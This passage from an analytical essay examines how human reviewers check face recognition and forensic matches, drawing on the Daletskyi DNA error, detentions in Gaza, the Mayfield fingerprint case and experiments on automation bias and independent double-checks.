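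A laboratory expert concluded in April 2023 that Daletskyi's mother could be the mother of the dead person, and recommended a further test. *He was buried, but returned alive* (Bodnia, 2026) reports that the law didn't require the test and nobody did it. The family buried the remains with military honours. In February 2026, Daletskyi came home in a prisoner exchange.

Several people at the laboratory would normally have reviewed such a result. One of its department heads told Bodnia that an expert first analyses the profiles, a more experienced colleague reviews that work, and a further review follows when the report is drafted. All of them look at the same profiles from the same relative. If an unrelated woman's DNA happens to resemble that of the remains, each reviewer can work carefully and still approve the match.

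The strength of the evidence behind the high percentage also depends on the base rate. It would be very strong evidence if police already had good reason to think that these remains belonged to this woman's son. But a register compares many bodies with many relatives. The 2026 figures of 40,000 samples from bodies and 170,000 from relatives give 6.8 billion possible pairs. If one unrelated pair in a million looked this closely related, the register would produce about 6,800 coincidental matches.

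The real number must be far lower, or staff must reject most coincidences on other grounds, because the interior ministry says this is the only such error it knows of. It is also possible that other families have buried strangers without knowing it. The ministry is now reviewing earlier conclusions that relied on one method or one relative, and its laboratories will use at least two methods or two relatives in future.

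Officials disagree about the cause. An expert told prosecutors that faulty reagents could have produced the match. The laboratory rejects this because it tests a control sample alongside each case. Either way, a test on another relative could have exposed the error. The laboratory eventually tested Daletskyi's daughter at a prosecutor's request, and her profile produced no match.

Evidence outside the laboratory also gave reasons to doubt the identification. Daletskyi was a soldier, missing since May and possibly a prisoner, while the remains came from a civilian car found at the end of September. A board of the kind INTERPOL recommends might have asked how he came to be in the car.

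### Detention at a checkpoint

On 19 November 2023, the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha was walking south through Gaza with his family. Minutes after he passed an Israeli checkpoint, someone asked him to step out of the crowd, and he put down the three-year-old son he was carrying. *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza*, a March 2024 New York Times story by Frenkel, reprinted by Asharq Al-Awsat, opens with this scene.

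The Committee to Protect Journalists' profile *Mosab Abu Toha* reports that Israeli forces held him for 54 hours. He says soldiers beat him, injuring his nose and teeth. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF enhances wartime surveillance, deploys facial recognition in Gaza* relays the Times's account that face recognition had identified him and that the military told him on his release that his interrogation had been a "mistake". The military publicly explained its actions by citing intelligence about "interactions between several civilians and terror organizations" in Gaza. About six months into the war, when Marketplace interviewed Frenkel, the Israeli government had not publicly acknowledged the face recognition programme.

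It is unclear from these accounts what went wrong. The software may have confused his face with another man's, or it may have recognised him correctly and the intelligence that put him under suspicion was wrong. The military's explanation fits the second possibility better, since it concerns his supposed contacts. If the intelligence was wrong, someone would have had to examine it before the detention to catch the mistake.

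Israeli officers told the Times that the military's facial recognition system in Gaza sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants. ITC.ua's *Israel has launched a massive facial recognition program in the Gaza Strip* lists grainy footage and covered faces among the causes. The military used software from the Israeli company Corsight and supplemented it with Google Photos, a consumer service for sorting pictures. One officer thought Google's tool worked better than Corsight's.

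According to IAPP's *Israel establishes facial recognition program*, Israel's facial recognition programme began as a search for Israeli hostages, and the military later used it to find people with ties to Hamas. That change should have brought stricter checks. Analysts looking for a hostage can reasonably follow up a weak match, because a false match may waste a few hours but a missed one may lead to the hostage's death. If soldiers use an equally weak match to detain somebody, they may detain an innocent person.

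Ukraine has also used Clearview at checkpoints, and an official there told the company that the system let staff quickly confirm the details of detained suspects. Conor Healy, a face recognition specialist at the research firm IPVM, told the BBC that the technology should never be a pass-or-fail test that could get someone imprisoned or killed. His objection does not rule out a brief stop, and one look at the photographs could justify asking the traveller from the bus for his papers. Before detaining him, the soldiers should take a fingerprint, have someone read the file behind the watchlist entry, and then have an officer who took no part in the match hear his account.

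### Accusing a war-crimes suspect

Accusing someone of a war crime calls for stricter checks than detention does, at least before anyone publishes a name. Investigators usually have far more time than soldiers at a checkpoint, and if they miss a true match, they can search the preserved footage again later, perhaps with better software. A false accusation is much harder to withdraw once the name is public.

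Officials under pressure may do the opposite. In April 2022, Fedorov posted the name, home town and photograph of a man he said had been filmed mailing looted clothes from Belarus to Russia. The accusation may have been correct, but the man had no hearing at which to dispute it before Fedorov made it public.

Face searches also produce suspects quickly. The Ukrainian prosecutors who looked for children in Crimea said that in one month they had identified and obtained evidence on 70 members of an armed group that helped Russia occupy the peninsula. A name and a picture in a group's uniform may show that someone belonged to it, but linking that person to a particular crime takes other evidence, such as proof of where he was on the day it happened.

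The main international guidance for this work is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the UN human rights office published with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. It is for investigators who rely on public online material, such as social media posts and satellite images. According to the United Nations summary, it covers how to gather, analyse and preserve the material, and how to protect people's safety while doing so. *Ethical considerations for open-source investigations into international crimes* describes one of its aims as making methods more consistent between professions. Journalists and human rights researchers, for example, often follow different rules about hiding their identities online.

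The blog post *Berkeley Protocol* (2025) lists six phases of the work: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis. Suppose an investigator finds a video of a soldier leading prisoners behind a building. She first assesses whether it is relevant and plausibly genuine, then collects it and preserves a copy that others can examine later. During verification, she checks whether the video is authentic and where and when it was filmed. She analyses what it proves about the soldier only after these checks.

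Following the phases in order protects the suspect, even though a face search could give the investigator a name at the start. An accurate match in a video with the wrong date would place a person at a crime he had nothing to do with. The preserved copy also lets a defence lawyer or a second investigator repeat the identification without relying on the first investigator's notes.

Daletskyi's case shows how investigators can correct a mistaken identification, although this one concerned a victim. The remains from the convoy were evidence in a war-crimes investigation, so the wrong name affected the case as well as the family. In July, August and October 2025, freed prisoners who had met Daletskyi reported that he was alive, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian defender believed dead since 2022 comes home from captivity* (2026). Investigators questioned two servicemen, who said they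 had been in captivity with him until 2024. In December a prosecutor ordered an exhumation, and after Daletskyi's return a specialist took a new DNA sample from him.

Daletskyi's fellow prisoners had no reason to accept the official record, and his return proved it wrong. A man wrongly accused of shooting at the convoy might find it harder to correct the error. He would have to prove that he was elsewhere, perhaps with witnesses from his own army whom the investigators wouldn't believe. His accusers therefore need to look for evidence that would clear him before they name him.

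### Attack

An attack fails every part of the test except, sometimes, the part about time. The harm is death, which nobody can reverse, and the targeted person usually learns of the identification too late to object. In 2022, the digital rights group Privacy International urged Clearview to stop its work in Ukraine, warning that users could mistake civilians for soldiers.

The test applies when the decision to attack depends on an identification or classification, as with the disputed Israeli system for proposing targets. Someone then has to check identity, status and presence separately. These checks are in addition to the attacker's legal duty to verify targets. Many attacks don't depend on a name or a list. If someone is firing at a patrol, the soldiers can see what makes him a target without knowing who he is.

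The strongest reason for accepting fewer checks is that people can also die when a match is missed, because a fighter who escapes may attack a village the next day. That risk belongs in the comparison of harms and can justify acting with less than complete certainty. But the estimate of the risk assumes the identification is correct. If the man targeted is an electrician, letting him go endangers no one, so the danger posed by the wanted man can't make up for weak evidence that this is him.

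## What one human reviewer catches and misses

Untrained people comparing difficult pairs of photographs do worse than a commander might hope a soldier would, which is to catch nine false matches in ten and reject only one true match in ten. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested 801 volunteers on false matches made by four commercial face recognition algorithms.

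The researchers ran each algorithm on passport-style photographs of about 2,100 people and found the thresholds that gave false match rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. They then sorted the false matches into three groups by the strictest threshold each pair passed. Pairs in the easiest group passed the 1 in 1,000 threshold but not the 1 in 10,000 threshold, and pairs in the hardest group passed the 1 in 100,000 threshold but not the 1 in a million threshold. From each group, they took the three pairs that the algorithm had scored as most alike.

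Each volunteer judged 12 pairs on a tablet, nine of them false matches and three true ones. The answers ranged from "absolutely certain" the people were different to "absolutely certain" they were the same. The researchers counted the middle answer, "I am not sure", as "different". The volunteers had no training in comparing faces and no time limit, and nobody told them what the algorithm had decided.

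The reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the easiest false matches, about 10% of the middle group (inferred from the published sensitivity scores), and 21% of the hardest. They accepted only 67% of the true matches, so they would have turned away a third of the people the software had correctly recognised.

Edakoth and colleagues found that detection of false matches fell from about 91% to 79% at the strictest setting, while wrong acceptances more than doubled. In their discussion, they write that detection fell by more than half, which is a larger decline than their results show.

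Psychologists describe such results with two quantities. The criterion is how much likeness a person demands before answering "same". Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the person tells the two kinds of pair apart:

d′ = z(share of true matches accepted) − z(share of false matches accepted)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so someone who guesses scores 0. The volunteers scored 1.81 on the easiest false matches and 1.24 on the hardest.

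### Why stricter thresholds leave harder errors

A stricter threshold removes the false matches that the software scores as least alike. The ones left are the closest lookalikes, and many of these also fool people. The reviewer therefore gets fewer false matches but misses a larger share of them.

Edakoth and colleagues warn that this increases the risk in high-security uses. Reviewers are more likely to pass each false match they see at a stricter threshold, but they see far fewer of them. In a million comparisons between different people, a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers like these volunteers would pass about 88. At 1 in 100,000, the software produces 10 and reviewers would pass about two, with most of the improvement coming from the software. A commander who wants to detain fewer innocent people should still choose the stricter threshold, if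 he can accept the extra missed matches.

The algorithm also affected how well people could check its matches. All four algorithms missed no more than 1% of true matches at every threshold, but the sensitivity scores imply that volunteers wrongly accepted about 17% of the hardest false matches from two of them and about 29% from another.

Edakoth and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may rely on much the same features as people. An algorithm that uses other features will sometimes confuse two faces that look plainly different to a person, and a reviewer can easily catch that mistake. The overlap seems to be partial, because Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, found a correlation of only about 0.5 between people's ratings of likeness and an algorithm's scores for pairs that showed the same person.

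However, the hardest group had only three pairs per algorithm, so one unusually close pair of lookalikes could account for much of the difference. A buyer should test reviewers on many more of each product's false matches, preferably with faces from the region where the army will use it.

Error rates at a real checkpoint could be higher or lower. The researchers picked the hardest false matches in each group and the lowest-scoring true matches above the strictest threshold, so reviewers would probably accept more than 67% of ordinary true matches. But the test was also easier in some ways, because the photographs were frontal and evenly lit, the researchers had removed twins, and a larger gallery would have contained closer lookalikes. Volunteers judged one pair at a time rather than a list. They may also have leaned towards answering "different" because nine of their 12 pairs were false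 matches.

### One reviewer at the checkpoint

The device at the contested town raises 45 true and 100 false alerts at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, which corresponds to the hardest group of false matches. If the soldier performed like the volunteers, he would decide as follows:

| Soldier's answer | True alerts | False alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 30 | 21 | 51 |
| Rejects | 15 | 79 | 94 |

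An alert that the reviewer accepts would be correct about 59% of the time, compared with 31% before the check. These rates come from other settings and are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them for tired soldiers reviewing images taken at dusk.

The soldier spares 79 innocent travellers, but 21 others still face detention and 15 people on the watchlist go free. The soldier's check does less harm than detaining everyone who sets off an alert, unless releasing a listed person is more than about five times as bad as detaining an innocent one. Some commanders would say it is if the list consists of bomb-makers, and they would have a good reason to take fingerprints before releasing anyone based on a glance.

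In the quiet season, when only five listed people pass, the same soldier would accept about three true alerts and 21 false ones, so seven out of every eight people he accepted would be misidentified.

### Choosing from a list of candidates

An investigative search gives the reviewer a harder job because it returns several lookalikes at once. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) used software that predates the current generation to search a database of more than a million Australian passport photographs. Participants saw the eight closest faces and had to pick the applicant or say that the applicant was absent. Half the lists included an older photograph of the applicant.

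Passport staff who used this software in their daily work were right 48% of the time, the same as untrained students and members of the public. Rejecting every list would have scored 50% but found no one. Specialist facial examiners were right 69% of the time, but White and colleagues tested only seven of them, and each list stayed on the screen for only 18 seconds.

Children were even harder to match than adults. In an experiment without the time limit, students were right on 45% of lists for adults and 39% of lists for children aged 6 to 13, even though the children's two pictures were taken closer together (about six years apart, compared with almost ten for adults). This adds to the case for requiring strict proof before anyone hands over a child.

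Better software hasn't stopped reviewers from making mistakes. Argueta and colleagues summarise a 2024 study in which Clothier and colleagues compared lists from older and newer algorithms. With the newer lists, which contained more convincing lookalikes, examiners found the right person less often when that person was on the list and wrongly picked someone more often when the person wasn't.

Longer lists cause more errors too. When Heyer and colleagues gave Australian government examiners lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces, the examiners made more false identifications and found fewer of the people sought as the lists grew, according to the same summary. In the American case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested, the examiner chose the face that the algorithm had ranked ninth in a list of 243.

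### Trained examiners and super-recognisers

A soldier at a checkpoint can also look at the traveller, but this may help less than expected. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, had passport officers compare photographs with the people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. They were no better than students at comparing faces, and their accuracy was unrelated to their length of service or training.

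Specialists are better at comparing faces. Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) describes an experiment by Phillips and colleagues in which students got more than 30% of difficult comparisons wrong, while professional groups averaged less than 10%. Nine of the 87 professionals made no mistakes. Examiners learn not to trust the overall impression of a face and to compare its features one by one. This takes time, and White and colleagues cite evidence that examiners' advantage is greatest when they can look for longer and the pictures are good.

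Super-recognisers are people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) reviews research in which they compared strangers' faces more accurately than most people and, on difficult pairs, needed to see a closer likeness before answering "same". That caution is useful where a false match could lead to someone being detained.

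It's unclear how much of the examiners' advantage comes from training. The Australian passport office had no formal selection test for its examiners in 2015, but people who were good at the work may have been more likely to stay in it. Among all the passport staff White and colleagues tested on lists, accuracy ranged from 20% to 85%. An army could therefore gain a lot by testing soldiers and giving the job to those who score highest, whatever their rank or experience.

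### When the reviewer knows the machine's verdict

Edakoth and colleagues did not tell their volunteers what the algorithm had decided, but the soldier at the bus knows from the start, because the device shows an alert only when the software has found a match.

Howard and colleagues tested how being given an answer affects people's judgment of whether two faces match. They gave volunteers 12 pairs of faces on paper. One group saw only the faces, while the others also saw a label that read "same person" or "different people" and supposedly came from a computer or another person. The labels carried no information, since for each pair, half the volunteers who saw labels got one label and the other half got the opposite.

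Volunteers wrongly accepted 25% of the pairs of different people as matches when the label read "same person", 17% when it read "different people" and 19% when there was no label. The margins of error for "same person" and no label overlap, so that difference is less certain than the one between the two labels. Volunteers could tell faces apart about equally well in each case, but the label changed how similar two faces had to look before they accepted a match. Labels attributed to a person swayed them as much as labels attributed to a computer, although more of them said they distrusted other people's ability to identify someone than a computer's. A second reviewer who hears the first one's answer may therefore be swayed in the same way.

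If the alert raised the soldier's rate of wrong acceptances by the same proportion as the "same person" label did, the rate would rise from 21% to about 28%. He would then accept about 28 false alerts and 31 true ones, so an accepted alert would be right about 53% of the time instead of 59%.

Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that people depend more on the software when surgical masks cover the faces. A scarf worn against dust at a checkpoint might have the same effect.

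One remedy is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the system's verdict. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, had 129 people do this, then showed them a simulated system's answer and let them change their minds. The system was right 92.3% of the time, and the participants knew this. Their average accuracy rose from 65% to 79%.

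However, their accuracy fell on the six pairs where the system was wrong. People who had called their first answer a guess switched to the system's wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 7% for people who had felt definite. They also switched more often overall when they had seen the faces for only two seconds instead of ten. Hua and colleagues expected the shorter viewing time to make them accept more of the system's errors too, but found no reliable sign of that. With only two errors at each viewing time, the experiment could easily have missed such an effect.

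The reviewer's job at a checkpoint is to catch the software's errors, and people aren't good at this once they know its answer. *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports experiments in which participants often failed to correct the system, even when it erred only on pairs that people find easy. They also overruled many of its correct decisions. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes a skilled minority who achieved more with the software than they or the software could alone. Some people argue for showing reviewers the software's verdict because it makes the average reviewer more accurate, which is a fair argument if the aim is one good answer. Hua and colleagues point to a better way to use both judgements: let the person and the software decide separately, then combine the results statistically.

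How the software presents its answer also affects the errors reviewers make. Mueller and colleagues showed one group only "match" or "mismatch", and gave another group the similarity score as well and explained the threshold. Accuracy improved by about the same amount in both groups. But the group without the score leaned more towards "match" and made more errors on pairs of different people, while the group with the score was more careful when the score was close to the threshold. Reviewers who must see the software's answer should therefore also see the score and know what the threshold is.

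Mueller and colleagues made only one pair in ten a mismatch because impostors are rare at real borders. They cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed nearly half the mismatches when they were that rare, and a quarter when they made up half the pairs. A checkpoint with a short list and a strict threshold could have the same problem, because most of its alerts are right. The soldier would get used to answering "yes", and his check would protect the occasional innocent traveller less.

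### A procedure for the first check

Commanders should choose reviewers by testing them on pairs that the software has confused and on difficult true matches, so that nobody can pass by rejecting everything. Instructors should teach reviewers to compare features one at a time, which has made inexperienced people more accurate in experiments. They should also tell reviewers after each practice pair whether they were right. Some recommended training methods haven't improved accuracy, so instructors need to test reviewers again after training.

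Before comparing the faces, the reviewer should decide whether the pictures are good enough. In *Mask-up* (Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee, 2024), 85 people matched faces that software had covered with masks, and they were right only about 40% of the time. Matching covered faces takes particular skill, even for experts. *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage* (Noyes, 2025) found that examiners and professional teams outperformed other people on such pictures. The army should set limits in advance for coverings, blur, the angle of the head and the age of the stored photograph. If the new picture falls outside those limits, the soldier at the bus can easily ask the traveller to lower his scarf and face the camera again. If the stored picture is the bad one, a new photograph won't help and the soldiers need another kind of evidence.

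If the software returns a list, it should be short. Ten faces is a sensible upper limit given Heyer's results, although White and colleagues found many errors with only eight. A short list will sometimes leave out the right person, so investigators who have time can check a second list.

The screen should show the pictures without the score, the rank or the recommended action until the reviewer has recorded an answer. Telling people to ignore the verdict isn't enough. Hua and colleagues recount an early experiment in which people followed on-screen verdicts despite instructions to disregard them. Even with the score hidden, a soldier who sees only alerts knows that the software found a match. To hide that, the device would have to mix in pairs that the software had rejected, which takes time and is more practical in an office than beside a bus.

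The reviewer's answer should stay on record. If it differs from the software's, someone should look for new evidence instead of asking the reviewer to reconsider. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* describes experiments with other arrangements, including advice that appears on request or only when it contradicts the person's first answer. These may suit work that aims for the best joint answer, but reviewers who can still change their answer may abandon a correct objection.

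A reviewer should also record which features agree and which differ. Ears, scars and the shape of the nose are more useful than hair. Argueta and colleagues noticed that participants in their photo-lineup experiment relied heavily on hairstyle and sometimes rejected correct photos of a person whose hair had changed. A soldier can dictate "same scar over left eye, ears differ" in a few seconds. The note may not make him more accurate, but it gives the lieutenant specific features to check.

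Long shifts also cause errors. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites findings that people get considerably worse at spotting mismatches over a single long session, so reviewers should rotate before they tire.

Finally, the reviewer must be free to answer "cannot tell". In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, people called about a quarter of their first answers guesses, and only 57% of those guesses were right, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they chose "definitely", they were still wrong about one time in four, so even a confident answer cannot replace other evidence.

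"Cannot tell" needs a consequence that doesn't punish the reviewer or the traveller. If it counts as "yes", soldiers will detain innocent people on a guess. If it always means release, soldiers who fear letting a bomb-maker through will stop giving that answer. At the bus, it should lead to a fingerprint check.

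## How to make a second check independent

The first soldier at the checkpoint accepts about 21 false alerts. A second soldier could catch some of them, but only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the lieutenant detains a traveller only if both soldiers accept the match. If each of them accepts a share p of a certain kind of alert, the share that both accept is:

p² + r·p(1 − p)

Here r is the correlation between the two soldiers' verdicts. If r is 0, knowing one verdict doesn't help predict the other, and the share is p × p. If r is 1, the soldiers always give the same answer, and the share is p, as it would be with one soldier.

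For values in between, r can be treated as the share of cases in which something sways both soldiers to the same answer. In the rest they judge separately, so they both accept r × p + (1 − r) × p² of the alerts, which is the same formula rearranged. The shared influence could be an unusually close likeness, a blurred picture, or the second soldier hearing the first one's answer.

True and false alerts need separate calculations because p differs. If each soldier still accepts 67% of the 45 true alerts and 21% of the 100 false ones, the results are:

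| Correlation between the soldiers | True alerts both accept | False alerts both accept | Share of accepted alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 20 | 4 | 82% |
| r = 0.5 | 25 | 13 | 66% |
| r = 1 (same as one soldier) | 30 | 21 | 59% |

At r = 1, the second soldier adds only a delay and another name on the form. The paperwork would look the same in all three cases.

A second check also rejects true matches. At r = 0, the two soldiers together reject 25 of the 45 true alerts. The device had already missed five of the 50 listed travellers, so the checkpoint would stop only 20 of the 50.

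Compared with one soldier, two independent soldiers spare about 17 more innocent travellers and release about 10 more listed ones. At a correlation of r = 0.5, they spare about eight more and release about five more. The ratio is the same, so correlation changes how much a second check does but not whether it is a good trade. The trade is bad if releasing a listed person is more than about 1.7 times as bad as detaining an innocent one, and a commander looking for bomb-makers may well think releasing one is that much worse. He should still keep the second check, but a disagreement should lead to a fingerprint test instead of a release.

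He could also find a better second reviewer. Suppose a trained examiner accepts 90% of true matches and 5% of false ones (invented figures), and her mistakes are unrelated to the soldier's. Together they would accept about 27 true alerts and one false one. She would reject only three of the true alerts that reach her, while a second untrained soldier would reject ten.

In the quiet season, with only five listed travellers, even two fully independent soldiers would accept about two true alerts and four false ones, so two in three of the people they detained would be misidentified.

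### When reviewers disagree

The table compares requiring both reviewers to accept with three other ways to combine reviewers' verdicts, again for 45 true and 100 false alerts. The figures for r = 0.5 assume that the same thing sways all the reviewers in half the cases.

| Rule | Accepted if r = 0 | Accepted if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers, both must accept | 20 true, 4 false (82% right) | 25 true, 13 false (66% right) |
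| Three reviewers, all must accept | 14 true, 1 false (94% right) | 22 true, 11 false (67% right) |
| Three reviewers, the majority decides | 34 true, 11 false (75% right) | 32 true, 16 false (66% right) |
| Two reviewers, and a third decides if they disagree | Same as majority | Same as majority |

A single reviewer accepts 30 true alerts and 21 false ones. Of the rules here, only a majority vote accepts more of the true alerts and fewer of the false ones. This works because each reviewer is right more often than wrong about both kinds of alert. If reviewers accepted more than half of the false alerts, a majority vote would accept even more of them than a single reviewer does.

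Referring disagreements to a third reviewer produces the same decisions with less work. If all three reviewers judged every alert, they would make 435 comparisons. With referral, two reviewers make 290, and the third looks only at the alerts on which the first two disagree, about 53. But the third reviewer must judge the pictures without knowing who said what. A captain who hears that his experienced sergeant said "yes" and a new recruit said "no" will probably decide which of them to believe instead of judging the pictures himself.

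At r = 0.5, about two-thirds of accepted alerts are correct under every rule in the table, so adding a third reviewer or changing the rule mostly changes how many people the soldiers detain. An army with three reviewers in the same room might gain more by separating two of them than by adding a fourth.

If the reviewers are independent, the choice of rule depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. A majority rule accepts about 13 more true alerts than a rule that two reviewers must agree, and about seven more false ones. Unanimity is therefore better if acting on a false match is more than about twice as bad as missing a true one, as it usually is before an attack. Investigators looking for a missing child could instead follow up any match that at least one of two reviewers accepts. With the error rates used here, they would keep 40 of the 45 true matches but also have 38 false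 leads.

### Four experts and the wrong fingerprint

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent it to other police forces through INTERPOL. The US Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) describes what happened after the FBI received it.

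An FBI computer searched millions of prints and listed 20 candidates. The man who had left the print wasn't in the database, so all 20 were wrong. But one of them, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield, had a fingerprint that looked unusually similar. On 19 March, an FBI examiner concluded that the two prints came from the same finger. A second examiner, who knew this conclusion, verified it. The head of their unit then reviewed their results and agreed.

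The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance. On 13 April it learned that the Spanish police laboratory had compared the prints and found no match. Two days later, before finding out why the Spanish examiners disagreed, the FBI's examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident". The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. A court then appointed an independent expert, who on 19 May also concluded that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, Spain told the FBI that it had matched the print to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield left jail the next day, after two weeks.

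Examiners compare the points where fingerprint ridges end or split. Ten such points on the Madrid print fitted both Mayfield and Daoud reasonably well. The FBI examiners believed at least 15 fitted Mayfield, but the rest matched nothing on Daoud's finger. The examiners had seen features in Mayfield's clear print and then mistakenly read them into murky parts of the Madrid print. They also noticed that the upper left part of the Madrid print didn't fit Mayfield at all, but explained it as a separate touch, perhaps by another person.

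A stricter rule might not have helped, because the FBI examiners thought they had 15 matching points, more than the 12 that Spain and several other countries required. One of the outside experts who advised the inquiry argued that it would have helped, because anyone who applied the rule properly would have counted fewer than 12.

It is less clear how much the second examiner's knowledge of the first verdict mattered. The head of the unit admitted that his high regard for his two colleagues had biased his review, and he hadn't done a full examination himself. The second examiner declined an interview and had left no notes. Colleagues said he wouldn't let another examiner's verdict influence him, and he had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints rather than rely on a digital copy. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General also gave weight to the fact that the court's expert,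 who didn't work for the FBI, made the same mistake. It concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to blame the FBI's verification procedure for this error, although it recommended blind checks.

The expert's mistake is weaker evidence than this suggests. He was under no pressure to agree with a colleague, but he knew the expected answer because the court had asked him to review an identification the FBI had already made. His verdict therefore can't show what an examiner who didn't know that answer would have concluded. The prints may still have been similar enough to mislead most examiners, blind or not, but the Spanish examiners weren't misled, which suggests that careful people could see the differences.

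The FBI's verifiers were probably less likely to say "no" because a supervisor had to resolve any disagreement and might rule that one of the examiners had made an error. The head of the unit had never had to resolve such a dispute since taking over in 2001, although his staff had completed thousands of identifications. The first examiners may have been very careful because they knew someone would check their work, or the verifiers may have been screening out very little.

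By the time the Spanish result arrived, the examiners had also learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. One of them admitted that the laboratory might have reconsidered the match more sceptically if it had been with someone less suspicious. These facts had no bearing on whose fingerprint was on the bag, but the inquiry found that they probably contributed to the failure to reconsider, though not to the original error. At a checkpoint, a second soldier who sees the words "wanted for making roadside bombs" could likewise be less willing to question a match.

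### What blind repetition catches

After the Mayfield case, an FBI review committee called for research on how accurate fingerprint examiners are. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) tested 169 examiners on about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744. Each pair had one print like those from crime scenes and one taken from a known person. The non-matching pairs were difficult ones from searches of a database covering more than 58 million people. Examiners worked alone and didn't know anyone else's answers, so comparing their verdicts shows what a blind second check might catch.

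In 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people, the examiners declared a match six times, and no two examiners made the same false match. On average, about 18 examiners compared each non-matching pair, so a false match could typically be compared with about 17 other opinions. In five of the six cases, a large majority of the other examiners correctly said that the prints came from different people, and in the sixth most said they couldn't tell. A second examiner who didn't know the first verdict would very probably have caught all six.

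Examiners missed true matches far more often, wrongly excluding 7.5% of them, and 85% of examiners made this mistake at least once. If their mistakes were unrelated, two examiners would both exclude the same true match in 0.56% of cases (7.5% × 7.5%). Ulery and colleagues estimated the actual figure at 0.85%, because some pairs are harder for everyone. Putting these figures into the formula gives a correlation of about 0.04, so the examiners' mistakes were nearly independent.

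That is encouraging for blind checks, but they might not have caught the error in Mayfield's case. The inquiry into his case described such a close resemblance between two people's prints as extremely unusual, and the experiment's 224 non-matching pairs may not have included one like it. An army that searches large databases every day will eventually find one. Reviewers' errors can have a low correlation across ordinary cases even if all the reviewers fail on the few lookalikes that matter most. Six false matches are also too few to measure the correlation precisely. Another limitation is that the examiners knew they were being tested.

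Asking the same person to look again is a weaker check than asking someone else. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 of the examiners after about seven months. None of the four false matches in the retest recurred, but examiners repeated 30% of their own wrong exclusions. Based on the earlier figures, a different examiner would repeat a wrong exclusion only about 11% of the time (0.85 ÷ 7.5). At the checkpoint, the lieutenant would do better to ask someone else than to have the soldier check again.

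Firearms examiners, who judge whether a particular gun fired a bullet, seem to show the same pattern. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) analyses a 2023 test in which about 280 examiners compared bullets with samples from a known gun. Three of the bullets came from another gun, and examiners wrongly matched them to the known gun in 19% of comparisons. If each examiner's three verdicts had been independent, nearly half of the examiners would have made at least one such mistake. Only 22% did, so those who got one bullet wrong usually got the others wrong too. Part of the reason may be that the bullets in some test kits carried clearer marks than in others, since poor evidence can also lead an examiner to repeat a mistake.

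Nurses distinguish between independent and prompted double-checks of drug doses. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription before hearing the first nurse's answer. In a prompted check, the first nurse holds up the syringe and asks, "Five millilitres, right?" The second nurse may still do the calculation, but it is much easier to just agree.

Scurich and Albright know of only one study that measured the effect of verification in firearms work. In real cases at a European laboratory, the odds that the second examiner would disagree were five times as high if he didn't know the first verdict. For example, if informed examiners disagreed in 2% of cases, blind ones would disagree in about 9%. Knowing the first verdict had a larger effect when the first examiner had a higher professional status than the second.

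Nobody knew the right answers in those cases, so some of the extra disagreements may have been new mistakes. The study shows that informed examiners' verdicts depended on each other, but it doesn't show that blind examiners were more accurate. Scurich and Albright nevertheless call non-blind verification "worse than ineffective" because it makes people think two examiners reached the same conclusion independently. That goes too far if it means an informed reviewer can never catch an error. But in the 2023 test, one examiner made a false match, and a colleague who knew his conclusion confirmed it without further discussion. Anyone reading that file would have trusted the result more than one examiner's opinion deserved.

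### Why a witness can repeat the software's error

A witness seems more independent than a second examiner. Suppose a villager saw the bomb-maker burying a device, and investigators show her photographs of six men, including the traveller from the bus. She has never seen the software's score and doesn't know whom the soldiers suspect. If she picks the traveller, two very different sources appear to agree.

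Argueta and colleagues tested how often people pick an innocent man whom a face search has chosen. Their 104 participants learned a man's face by sorting photographs into two piles, one of him and one of other people. After a short break, they saw a lineup of six more photographs, one at a time, and said whether each showed him. In most lineups, the researchers had replaced him with the man a face recognition algorithm ranked as most similar to him in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or 24,000 images. The other five pictures, known as fillers, stayed the same.

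| Size of gallery | Participants who chose the innocent lookalike | Participants who chose anyone | Share of all choices that fell on the lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 images | 8.2% | 40% | 20% |
| 5,000 images | 8.7% | 43% | 20% |
| 24,000 images | 20.2% | 63% | 32% |

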